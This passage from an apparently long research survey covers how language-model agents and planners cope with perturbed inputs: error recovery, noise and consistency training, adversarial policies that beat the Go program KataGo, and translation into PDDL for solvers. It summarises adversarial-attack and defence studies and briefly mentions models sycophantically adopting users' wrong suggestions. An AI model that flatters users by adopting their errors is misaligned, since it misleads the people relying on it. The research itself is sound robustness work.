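Model size makes a similar difference in *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026). The researchers gave 13 models the first lines of a solution to a school maths problem and asked them to finish it. When one calculation in those lines was changed to give a wrong result, accuracy fell from 80% to 22% for Ministral 3B and from 95% to 39% for Gemma 3 4B. The larger models lost at most 8 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost none. Each test had 100 problems, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the gap between the smallest and largest models is far too big for that.

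In one solution, GPT-4o mini was given a button count with the error 42 + 14 = 54. It halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another, Gemini 3 Flash was given 40 − 7 = 89, but it called this a typo, used 33 and got the right total.

A model that gives the right answer after an edit to its reasoning may have corrected the false step or simply ignored it. Jia and Mu (2026) distinguish the two in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took reasoning by Gemma 2 9B that had led to a correct answer, edited one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue.

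| Questions | Clean accuracy | Wrong answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On school maths, the model nearly always ignored the edit and hardly ever mentioned it. It could apparently work out the answer without its written steps. On hard questions it needed those steps, so a false step did more damage. Difficulty mattered much more than the kind of edit. Changing numbers led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths but 64.5% on long arithmetic expressions.

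The exact rate for hard reasoning is uncertain. People who checked a random sample put it at 24%, while the automatic labels put it at 44%, though it was still higher than for the other two sets. A model may also have got some of the hard questions right by luck, and could fail on those after any interruption. All three models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The one trained for reasoning, on DeepSeek R1's outputs, followed false steps much less often, with wrong answers in 2.7% to 16.8% of cases.

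### Why recovery is common in some studies and rare in others

The studies differ in where the error came from, whether the agent could check it, and how long the task was.

| Study | Source of the error | Means of checking it | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Recum and colleagues | Inserted into the model's reasoning | The full problem is in the prompt | One chain of thought | Recovery nearly always |
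| Aravindan and Kejriwal | Inserted into a partial solution | Redo one sum | A few lines | Losses of 0 to 8 points for large models, up to 58 for small ones |
| Jia and Mu | Inserted into the model's reasoning | Harder on harder questions | One chain of thought | Wrong answers in 4% to 41% of cases for the main model |
| Lyu and colleagues | Added to the information the agent receives | Often no independent source | 3 to 13 turns | 17% of effects that spread later disappeared |
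| Li and Cai | The agent itself | Varies | Tool-use tasks of many steps | 19% of wrong steps corrected |

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often correct a mistake when it comes from a user but miss the same mistake in their own output. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that this "blind spot" averages 64.5% across 14 open-weight models and that adding the word "Wait" reduces it by 89.3%.

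On its own, though, this would predict the opposite of the pattern in the table, where models recovered well from errors in their own reasoning and badly from errors that came from outside. One reason is that von Recum and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length, which routinely recheck their own steps. The inserted errors also came from another model, and the change of style may have been noticeable, since the tested models sometimes wrote "Wait" even after a correct step that another model had supplied. The mistakes a model makes itself usually fit what it already treats as true, which may be why Qwen3-8B corrected so few of its own.

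The possibility of checking explains more. A model that reads a false sum can redo it, and a model that reads a false rule can return to the problem, which is still in its context. If someone alters the measurements in a scientific task, every later calculation can be flawless and still give the wrong answer. Two tests by Aravindan and Kejriwal point the same way. A wrong sum that replaced the right one cost models 18 points on average. A wrong sum attributed to the problem's author, with the right one still beside it, cost only 3. (The second kind was sometimes absurd, such as a negative volume of water, which also made it easier to reject.)

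Tool faults follow this pattern too. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials where a tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials where it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so some of the apparent detections must be false alarms.

In the two-state model, a longer run makes recovery more likely because it offers more chances to correct an error, and *r* stays the same however long the agent has been off track. In a real task, an agent that has used a false value in three later results has to find and correct the value and all three results, and by then it may treat their agreement as confirmation. This would make *r* fall with time, which fits the high share of lasting effects in SCIARP.

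### Early errors and late errors

The studies also differ on timing. In SCIARP, several perturbations did more harm late in a task. Changed terminology lowered success by about 3.4 points near the start and 9.6 near the end, and changed units lowered it by 3.7 and 10.9. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a late perturbation leaves less opportunity for correction, as the two-state model predicts.

Edits to a chain of thought did more harm when they came earlier. Jia and Mu found that 33.5% of answers were wrong when the edit came a quarter of the way through, 27.4% when it came halfway and 22.5% when it came at three quarters. Von Recum and colleagues found the same tendency.

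These results are compatible because the chance that a model accepts a false statement changes during a run. Near the end of a chain of thought, the model has already written most of a correct solution, so a false sentence contradicts much of the earlier text, and few remaining steps could depend on it. An early false sentence contradicts less and can affect everything after it. In SCIARP, however, each turn brings a new request, and a late change to the units may affect the number that the agent is about to report.

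Part of the effect of early edits may also come from the method. Cutting a chain off after a quarter of its length makes the model redo the other three quarters, and each redone step is another chance for a mistake, even if the model ignores the edit. Jia and Mu found wrong answers in 19.7% of cases with one or two steps left and in 41.0% with nine or more. A tester could separate the two causes by cutting the chains at the same places without editing them, having the model write several new continuations, and subtracting their error rate from the rate with edits.

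## Training on perturbed inputs

Training agents on perturbed inputs is an obvious remedy for brittleness. How well it works depends on whether the agent later faces the same perturbations, new kinds, or an attacker who searches for its remaining weaknesses.

### Worst cases and random noise

Adversarial training, as *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* formulates it, puts one optimization problem inside another:

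min over θ of (1/*N*) Σᵢ [ max *L*(θ, *x*ᵢ′), with *x*ᵢ′ in *D*(*x*ᵢ) ].

Here θ is the model's weights and *L*(θ, *x*ᵢ′) is its loss on a perturbed version of training input *i*. The inner maximum is the adversarial search described earlier, run against the current model. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the inputs the search finds. The search then repeats, because the new weights have different weak points.

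The trainer finds a damaging input and takes an ordinary training step on it. The worst input can change whenever the weights do, but Danskin's theorem, from optimization, still justifies the step for smooth loss functions if the search has found the true worst input. Searches over text rarely find it, so the model may remain vulnerable to some damaging wordings after training.

Most training of language-model agents uses random noise instead. It replaces the inner maximum with an average:

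min over θ of (1/*N*) Σᵢ [ average of *L*(θ, *x*ᵢ′), with *x*ᵢ′ drawn at random from *D*(*x*ᵢ) ].

The agent in the earlier example always fails on 5 of 1,000 rewordings. Training on random rewordings would include one of those five about once in 200 draws, and fixing all five would raise the agent's average success only from 99.5% to 100%. Adversarial training would concentrate on those five, if the search could find them. Random training takes much less compute and suits a shop with careless customers, but it protects less against a customer who is looking for the five.

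### When the agent sees the wrong state

Both formulas treat a run as a single input, but an agent can be misled at every step. Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, model this as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step, an adversary picks a state *ŝ* from a set of states close to the true state *s* and shows it to the agent. The agent chooses its action based on *ŝ*, but the action's effect depends on *s*. In the online shop, the agent might see a record that lists PayPal when the real order lists a credit card, and any refund it makes still moves real money.

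An older theory, the robust Markov decision process, assumes the worst about how the world responds to an action rather than about what the agent sees, as *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) explains.

Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training, copied directly from image classifiers, was ineffective in many reinforcement learning tasks, where a system tries actions and learns from rewards. They got much better results by penalizing the agent whenever a small change in its observation changed its choice of action. Their agents were not language models, but language-model research from 2025 and 2026 closely parallels both findings.

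### How NoisyAgent works

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, trained the open-weight models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on customer-service, delivery and travel tasks with random faults. Their method, NoisyAgent, works like this:

1. The agent attempts each task many times in parallel. (The paper gives both 32 and 64 as the number.) At first every attempt is clean. Later, up to half of them contain noise.
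2. For user noise, another language model changes the simulated customer's behaviour before the run starts, making the customer vague, inconsistent or long-winded. The customer's goal stays the same. For tool noise, the program alters some tool results during the run, so that a call fails or returns incomplete, misleading or cluttered data.
3. An evaluator gives each run a reward, and training makes the choices in better runs more likely.
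4. When the success rate on noisy runs comes within 5 percentage points of the rate on clean runs, the program adds more noise and makes it more severe.

In step 3, each run counts according to its advantage,

*A* = (*r* − μ)/σ,

where *r* is the run's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. NoisyAgent treats the clean and noisy attempts as separate groups. Suppose that 60% of clean attempts and 20% of noisy attempts succeed, with equal numbers of each and a reward of 1 for success. If all the attempts formed one group, the average advantage would be +0.41 for clean runs and −0.41 for noisy ones. Training would then discourage much of what the agent does under noise, simply because noisy tasks are harder. With separate groups both averages are zero, and a success under noise has an advantage of 2.0 instead of 1.2.

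The rule in step 4 has a weakness, because an agent that fails everything also has no gap between clean and noisy runs. NoisyAgent makes its random noise harder on a schedule, but it isn't adversarial training because it doesn't search for the faults that hurt the particular agent most.

### Where the improvement comes from

Any further training on customer-service tasks is likely to help a small model with customer service, noise or no noise. The right comparison is therefore with ordinary reinforcement learning on clean tasks. These are the success rates of Qwen3-8B in the retail domain:

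| Training | Clean tasks | Noisy tasks | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 35.3% | 24.1% | 11.2 | 32% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 46.5% | 31.8% | 14.7 | 32% |
| Reinforcement learning with noise | 47.6% | 36.4% | 11.2 | 24% |

Ordinary training accounts for 7.7 of the 12.3 points gained on noisy tasks, and adding noise accounts for the other 4.6. Ordinary training made the agent better at everything but did not change its relative degradation. Adding noise reduced relative degradation by about a quarter, but the agent trained with noise still lost exactly as many points under noise as the original model did.

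The 4.6-point difference in retail is 21 extra successes in 456 runs (114 tasks, four runs each), which would be weak evidence alone. But the same comparison favoured training with noise for both models in all six domains, by 1.3 to 7.0 points on noisy tasks, with an average of 4.2.

Training with noise also raised success on clean tasks in all 12 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. Chen and colleagues suggest that noise works like harder practice. This is reasonable, and Zhang and colleagues also saw robust training improve ordinary performance in some environments. However, the 12 comparisons rest on one reported training run per method for each model, and a second run might differ by a point or two. Still, the results make it unlikely that the noise seriously harmed ordinary performance.

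To find out which parts of the method matter, the researchers removed them one at a time and tested Qwen3-8B on the delivery tasks:

| Version | Clean tasks | Noisy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 22.3% | 21.5% |
| Noise at a fixed difficulty | 21.5% | 20.0% |
| No noise | 21.3% | 16.0% |
| Noise in every attempt | 14.8% | 13.3% |
| No training | 13.8% | 11.8% |

Putting noise in every attempt removed most of the benefit of training, and the agent did worse on noisy tasks than one that had never trained with noise. This is probably because a weak agent under constant noise seldom succeeds, so it has few good runs to learn from. The result fits Zhang and colleagues' warning about naive methods. The schedule mattered much less, adding 1.5 points on noisy tasks, or about 6 successes in 400 runs. Chen and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the separate advantages, so it is unknown.

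NoisyAgent also made fewer tool calls on noisy retail tasks, 11.4 per run compared with 13.7 after ordinary training, but it wrote about twice as much text to the customer. In one task, a customer wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse. The original model found both orders and got the customer's confirmation, then began recommending desk lamps and never made the return. NoisyAgent made both returns. NoisyAgent solved 23 noisy retail tasks that the original model failed, and in 78% of them the original model had collected all the information it needed but didn't act on it. That comparison leaves out the agent with ordinary training, so we can't tell whether the improvement came from the noise or just from practice on the tasks.

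The noisy test, *AgentNoiseBench*, uses nearly the same categories of fault as NoisyAgent, and eight of its twelve authors worked on both. The results therefore don't show how NoisyAgent would handle a fault outside those categories, such as the false tool descriptions that misled agents in Xu and colleagues' tests. According to an appendix, the training tasks came from the two benchmarks used for testing, but the main text describes newly generated ones. If the appendix is right, some test tasks may have appeared in training. That would inflate the scores of every trained agent in the comparison, so it doesn't explain why training with noise beat ordinary training.

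### Training for the same answer

Consistency training is a more direct approach, which trains a model to respond to a perturbed prompt as it would have responded to the clean one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used it on multiple-choice questions in which the user adds a cue, such as a stated preference for one of the answers. They tried two versions:

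- In the output version, the model answers the clean question, and the trainer uses that answer *y* as the target for the question with the cue. Training minimizes −log *P*(*y* | question with cue).
- In the activation version, training minimizes the squared difference between the model's internal numbers on the two prompts. It compares only the text that follows the cue, where the two prompts are identical.

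Neither version needs an answer key, which makes both easier to use. But if a model answers the clean question incorrectly, it also learns to answer incorrectly when the cue is present.

Both versions made Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its thinking mode off, less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion. Accuracy on ordinary questions held steady, and the output version raised it slightly in two of the larger Gemma models.

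*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) has a model answer several versions of a question, then trains it to bring the other answers closer to the majority answer, so it needs no clean prompt. Across 11 datasets, this raised both agreement between answers and average scores. The gains carried over to prompt formats left out of training, though a new format is only a small change from the ones the model trained on.

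### New kinds of perturbation

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) ran the most careful test of a larger step in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with four kinds of consistency training, including both versions from Irpan and colleagues. Every training prompt began with a cue suggesting an answer, such as "I believe the answer is B". They then counted how often a wrong cue made a model abandon a correct answer.

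All four methods helped on the trained cue. For Gemma, two removed at least three quarters of these errors and the other two removed about half. The methods helped less on five new kinds of cue, such as a distracting fact or a misleading worked example. The output version had almost no effect on Llama's errors with these new cues.

The training also helped less when the familiar cue was moved. When the suggestion came after the answer options instead of before the question, most of the benefit usually disappeared. When it came at the very end of the prompt, the activation version removed less than a tenth of the errors on both models, and the output version left Llama more easily misled than before any training. Only one method kept working fairly well for Llama. It uses reinforcement learning to match how often the model gives the suggested answer with and without the cue.

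Varying the position of the irrelevant sentence during training helped when the sentence came at the end of the prompt, but for Llama it halved the benefit when the sentence came at the beginning. The models seem to have learned to discount a particular sentence in a particular place rather than to ignore irrelevant text in general.

Training also made the models less likely to follow correct cues, which tests with only wrong cues would not show. Gupta and colleagues took questions that the models got wrong and gave them the right answer as a cue. The models followed these cues far less often after training, and the drop was about as large as for wrong cues. This is unsurprising, because ignoring the cue is the easiest way to satisfy all four methods, and four fifths of the training cues were wrong. A shop's agent trained this way might resist a customer who wrongly insists on PayPal, but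 also ignore one who correctly points out that it has opened the wrong order.

Changing the targets to reflect whether a cue was right mostly weakened the training without making it more selective. Gupta and colleagues point to another team's more promising method, which used cues that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers. Models trained this way kept their performance when the cue was right.

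As with NoisyAgent, some of the gain came from something other than the perturbed inputs. Training Gemma on its own answers without any cues achieved two thirds of the output version's reduction on the trained cue. Both models are small and old by the standards of 2026, and they answered without a chain of thought, so a frontier model might generalize better. Showing that would require tests with new cues, new positions and correct cues.

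Results on irrelevant text in maths problems are more encouraging. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) uses a program to generate problems. The program first sets the chain of quantities that leads to the answer, then adds others that play no part in it, which ensures that the added text is irrelevant. Models trained on problems with a lot of irrelevant text did better on problems with various amounts of it, including problems outside the range of their training. This is good evidence that the benefit extends to longer problems and different amounts of irrelevant text, but little evidence about faults such as a false tool result.

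### Go programs and the arms race

The hardest test of adversarial training in a planning system comes from the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones and capture groups of their opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, and KataGo needs only about 64 per move to beat the best human players.

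In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. Its training took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, though amateurs could beat it. It won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe until just before the opponent captured it.

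KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested the continued version of this defence and two others. One was an arms race of nine rounds, in which an attacker trained against the current defender and the defender then trained against the attacker. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the whole board differently. The table gives the attackers' win rates.

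| Defence | Attack known before | Attack trained against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None, 2022 | n/a | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2023 | 0% at 32 visits | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| More such practice, December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 81% at 512 visits, 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

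Every defence stopped or nearly stopped the old attack, but new attacks beat them all. Most of the new attacks still used rings, but changed their size or the stones inside them. People find these variants equally easy to handle, but the networks had apparently not learned the general idea. One attacker found an unrelated trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

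The defences had some effect. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, even after much more training. But the attacker with the 42% win rate had used about a quarter as much computation as the defender. In the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender, so Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for more efficient ways to generate varied attacks. The computation needed would be a serious obstacle for language-model agents, because a single run can take many minutes and tool calls.

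The final version of the paper appeared in April 2025, and there seems to be no later report of a Go program that withstood a newly trained attacker. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a network that combines two designs and reduced the ring attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. However, they measured this on 24 recorded games, and every defence in the table also looked good against a known attack.

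### A hostile opponent and a small edit

An opponent in Go does not perturb an input in the sense used so far. KataGo receives the correct board position, and the best move changes each time the opponent plays, so there is no clean run with the same right answer to compare. The opponent can also prepare a trap over a hundred moves, responding to KataGo's moves along the way. In the online shop, the opponent is less like a typo or a stray sentence than like a dishonest customer in a long conversation.

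Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested small edits to Go positions in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* They added one black and one white stone to a position, and used a stronger search to check that the chances of winning stayed almost the same and that each added stone was worth no more than passing. In 58% of the recorded games, they found an edit that made KataGo play a losing move at 50 visits. Amateur players confirmed that 90% of the examples they checked were obvious mistakes. The 58% is a worst-case figure, because the researchers searched for edits that caused mistakes, and more visits made the mistakes harder to produce. The results show that even a superhuman planner can fail after a small change that should not matter, but Lan and colleagues did not test whether training would fix this.

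Go should be an easy place to build a defence, since the rules are exact and the attacker can only make legal moves. The failures there are therefore discouraging for agents that read free text. But Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from learning only by self-play, and language models learn from far more varied material, so the Go results don't prove that adversarial training must fail for language models. They do show that a defender's success against past attacks is almost no evidence that it will withstand future ones.

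Two methods train reasoning models against an adversary that also learns. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026), the model replaces part of a correct chain of thought with a coherent error and must still reach the right answer. It does this only on questions it reliably solves, so most failures come from the planted error rather than the question's difficulty. In *Seirênes* (2026), an adversary writes distracting text for the problems, and the distractions change as the model learns to resist them.

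*Seirênes* also tests new perturbations, including maths problems with altered structure and numbers, and distracting sentences produced with different instructions from those used in training. But these tests do not search for the trained model's weak points. The equivalent of the Go experiments would be to freeze the trained model, give a new attacker a stated number of runs, and report how often the attacker wins.

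## Planning with solvers, programs and checkers

Developers can hand part of the planning to ordinary software instead of training a model to resist perturbations. This provides guarantees, but only for the formal problem the software receives, which a language model often has to write.

### Translating the task for a classical planner

The best-known design uses the language model only as a translator. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, tested it with GPT-4:

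1. For each domain, an expert writes the PDDL domain file once, with every action's preconditions and effects.
2. The model reads one worked example and a new task in English, then writes the problem file, which lists the objects, the start state and the goal.
3. A classical planner, Fast Downward, searches for a plan.
4. The model turns the plan back into English.

With this translation method and a worked example, GPT-4 solved 97 of 140 tasks in seven domains. It solved 24 when it wrote the plans itself with the same kind of example. Without the example, the translation method solved none. In one attempt, GPT-4 invented a fact called "empty" that the domain file didn't contain and left out the fact that block b1 was on the table. Most failures with the example also came from faulty problem files.

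### What the planner guarantees

A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid for the problem it was given, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Renaming doesn't change the plans of a PDDL problem, so a sound planner still returns only valid plans, and a complete planner with enough time still finds a plan if there is one. Under a time limit, renaming could make a small difference, for instance if a planner breaks ties alphabetically, but the planners' totals did not change in Corrêa and colleagues' tests.

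All of this applies to *T*(*x*), the model's translation of the user's text *x*. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) notes that a plan that is valid for *T*(*x*) may still not do what the user meant. A paraphrase *x*′ can't cause a planner error, but it can change the translation.

### A valid plan for the wrong problem

*On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (Huang and Zhang, 2024) includes a problem with four blocks. Blue is on red, yellow is on green, and red and green are on the table. The goal is a single tower of red, green, yellow and blue, from bottom to top. The paraphrase and the translator's mistake below are invented.

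| | Original wording | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Goal in English | Red on the table, green on red, yellow on green, blue on yellow | Stack blue on yellow on green, with red at the bottom |
| Goal in the problem file | red on table; green on red; yellow on green; blue on yellow | red on table; yellow on green; blue on yellow |
| Planner's result | Ten steps | Two steps: unstack blue from red, stack blue on yellow |
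| Final state | One tower of four blocks | A tower of three beside the red block |

The translator encoded "with red at the bottom" only as red being on the table, and dropped the condition that green is on red. The file is still well formed, the planner found a valid plan for it, and a program that checks the plan against the file would accept it.

Whether a dropped condition causes a visible failure depends on where it was. Suppose the translator omits a fact from the start state, so that the planner begins from *s* when the true state is a larger set *s*′. In basic PDDL, where preconditions and goals only require facts to be true, any action that is possible in *s* is also possible in *s*′. Its results keep the same relation:

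(*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*) ⊆ (*s*′ \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

A plan that works from the smaller set therefore works from the true state too. The omission may keep the planner from finding a plan, but it can't make the planner return a bad one. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the file for a delivery task omits the connection between two locations.

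Dropping a goal or a precondition has the opposite effect, because it allows plans that the real task rules out. In the online shop, a return has the precondition that the refund must go to the original payment method. If the translator left that out, a sound planner could send the money to PayPal instead.

### Renaming and natural wording

Huang and Zhang measured how two kinds of change affect translation and direct planning. Their models had to write both PDDL files, which is harder than the task in LLM+P. The template wording states each action's preconditions and effects almost as PDDL does, while the natural wording describes the game as a person might. The renamed version is the template wording with the "feast" and "craves" vocabulary. The table gives the number of correct plans for 100 Blocksworld problems.

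| Model | Method | Template | Natural | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Plans directly | 96 | 87 | 74 |
| o3-mini | Translates | 94 | 68 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | Plans directly | 29 | 33 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Translates | 89 | 60 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Plans directly | 86 | 91 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Translates | 84 | 81 | 54 |

Renaming harmed direct planning more than translation, while the reverse was true of natural wording. For o3-mini, translation eliminated the loss from renaming but nearly tripled the loss from natural wording. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 still lost 19 and 30 points from renaming when they used translation, so Huang and Zhang's description of translation as robust to renaming is too strong for those two models. Perhaps they lost points because a model can miscopy unfamiliar rules when it writes the domain file. The renamed problems were a different set of 100, so the comparisons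 involving renaming are rough.

Natural wording also produced more failures that the planner could not detect. In a delivery domain, the planner found plans for 64 of DeepSeek-R1's translations from the template, and all 64 were correct. It found plans for 51 of the translations from natural wording, but only 9 were correct.

The natural texts leave out facts that a person would infer, such as that the top block of a stack is free to move, so part of the loss comes from missing information rather than from the rewording. The results also cover only models from 2024 and early 2025.

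### Newer translators

The strongest models of 2026 translate much better. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave models the domain file and up to three attempts to write the problem file, with error messages between attempts. On one collection of problems, all 59 of GPT-5.5's completed translations passed every automatic check, but four did not match the reference problem in meaning. With a worked example, 98% of its translations matched. All 60 of Claude Opus 4.7's translations matched, with or without the example. However, the problem descriptions were fairly formal, and the researchers didn't vary the wording.

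Weaker models still produce many files that work but are wrong. Without an example, half of GPT-4.1-mini's translations on that collection passed the checks, but only 27% matched the reference. One of the checks was a language model that compared the English with the PDDL. When the researchers judged 24 outputs by hand, its verdicts matched theirs on just 13. It accepted 3 unfaithful translations and rejected 8 faithful ones.

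Repair can lead a model away from the original task. In three domains, it lowered GPT-4.1-mini's share of exact matches from 67% to 57% while hardly raising the share that passed the checks. An inexact match is not always an error, but when a repair loop stops as soon as the checks pass, the model can drop a condition they don't cover without being corrected.

*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) tests the harder job of writing both files from a short description. Its agent edits the files, runs the planner and has another language model review the plan. The researchers ran each plan in a simulator of the real task, so a valid plan for the wrong problem counted as a failure. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, the agent solved 89.6% of 106 problems, while the same model solved 74.5% when it planned directly with a chain of thought. Two older translation methods solved only 45.3% and 34.9%,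 so translation does not always beat direct planning.

In nine of the agent's 11 failures, the simulator rejected a plan that the planner had accepted. In a domain where a robot moves rings between pegs, the models often left out the unstated precondition that a ring can't move while another lies on top of it. The planner can't detect this omission. The reviewer, which read the plan and the English description but not the PDDL, often did, and it raised success in that domain from 40% to 93%. Laule and colleagues ran each setting only once, but that gap is too large to be chance.

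### Translation under paraphrase

No published study appears to paraphrase planning tasks in a controlled way and compare the PDDL before and after. The closest evidence comes from translating mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check statements and proofs.

Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, used fixed rules to make small edits, such as replacing "if … then" with "whenever". They report that the translations before and after the edit were equivalent in only 19% to 56% of cases. That sounds alarming, but a pair counts as inconsistent if either translation is invalid Lean, and the four OpenAI models they tested wrote valid Lean only 11% to 24% of the time even without a paraphrase. (The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the paper's own table, in which both versions were valid in at most 21%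 of pairs.)

That table allows a better estimate of the effect. Exactly one of the two versions was valid in about 3% to 11% of pairs, depending on the model and the problems. Paraphrasing made outputs valid about as often as it made them invalid, so it hardly affected the average. Random variation is an unlikely cause, because 50 repeated requests to each model gave identical outputs. When both versions were valid, they usually meant the same thing, so paraphrases in this study mostly caused errors that the software reports rather than valid statements of the wrong theorem.

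*Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) paraphrased both theorems and their proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score ranged from 17.2% to 22.5% across styles on one set of problems, and the ranking of models sometimes changed. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) tested two models and found that paraphrases affected both the meaning and the validity of translations.

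A planning system can avoid invalid files. In *DUPLEX* (2026), the language model only extracts facts from the text, and a script puts them into PDDL templates. The syntax is always correct, but the model can still miss a fact.

Models also handle small changes badly when the changes should alter the translation. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, added one-sentence constraints to planning tasks. Performance roughly halved, both when the models planned directly and when they translated the task for a solver. The constraints change the task itself, so this drop is not brittleness in the strict sense.

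### Generating and checking

A checker can also leave the planning to the model and reject its mistakes. In LLM-Modulo, a design that Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024, the loop works like this:

1. The language model proposes a complete plan.
2. External checkers, called critics, test it against the rules.
3. If a critic finds an error, its message goes into the next prompt and the model tries again.
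4. The loop ends when a plan passes or the attempts run out.

If the critics are sound, every plan they accept is valid under the rules and state they encode. A perturbation that makes the model plan worse then leads to more attempts rather than an invalid plan. If it lowers the chance that one attempt is valid from 50% to 30%, the chance of getting at least one valid plan in ten independent attempts falls only from 99.9% to 97.2%. Real attempts are not independent, though, because a model that has misread the task may make the same mistake in all ten.

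The critics need a formal statement of the rules, which many tasks lack. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, therefore had the model check its own plans. They prompted it to go through the actions in order, test each one's preconditions and write out the resulting state. On problems with three to five blocks, this raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, from 49.8% to 89.3%. On a hard set of delivery problems, accuracy rose only from 18.9% to 32.8%.

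Earlier researchers had found that models approved too many of their own bad plans. The new prompts reduced that problem, and with a majority vote over five critiques, accuracy on Blocksworld came close to what the same loop achieved with an external validator. But self-critique doesn't guarantee a correct plan. The same model does the planning and the checking, so if it misreads a sentence the first time, it may misread it again. A higher score on clean tasks doesn't show that it will read the sentence correctly the second time.

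Imitating a planner's search in text helps even less. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents answer the 1,040 questions about planning problems in ACPBench-Hard while keeping files of states still to explore, states already visited, dead ends and candidate answers. For seven of the eight models with a working agent, keeping these files brought no overall gain over an ordinary chain of thought.

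Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about single actions, such as which ones are possible now, but did little for questions about the whole space of states, such as whether a fact can ever become true. The models had at most 27 billion parameters, so frontier models of 2026 may do better. The agents also had no solver, so the result is not evidence against LLM+P or LLM-Modulo.

### Writing a program for a whole class of problems

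A language model can also write a program that solves every problem in a domain. Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, did this in four steps:

1. The model reads the PDDL domain file, two small problems and a sample program for a different domain.
2. It writes a Python program that receives a state and the list of actions possible in it, and picks one.
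3. The researchers generate many such programs, test them on ten small problems and keep the best.
4. That program runs on new problems, one action at a time, until it reaches the goal.

If the program crashes or picks an impossible action, the surrounding code picks a possible one at random. Every action in a plan is therefore possible at its step, and a run counts as a solution only if it reaches the goal. This makes the method sound, however bad the program is. It is not complete, because a bad program may run forever without reaching the goal.

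The programs solved 563 of 900 test problems, compared with 557 for the classical planner LAMA. They solved all 90 problems in each of six domains but none in Sokoban or Floortile. Some of their plans for delivery problems cost up to 100 times as much as LAMA's, partly because the programs sometimes took random actions that undid earlier ones. Using results on the small problems to choose between a program alone and a program combined with search raised the total to 630.

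Chen and colleagues also replaced all the names in the PDDL with symbols such as "p2" and "o1". For programs that choose actions, this helped in one domain and hurt in two. For programs that estimate how far a state is from the goal, it helped in three and hurt in two. These differences may partly reflect luck, because each result depends on the one program the researchers selected. Still, the results count against the idea that a model needs meaningful names to write a working planner.

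Once the program exists, it runs without the language model, so rewording a later request can't affect it. But someone still has to supply each new problem in PDDL.

### Code for word problems

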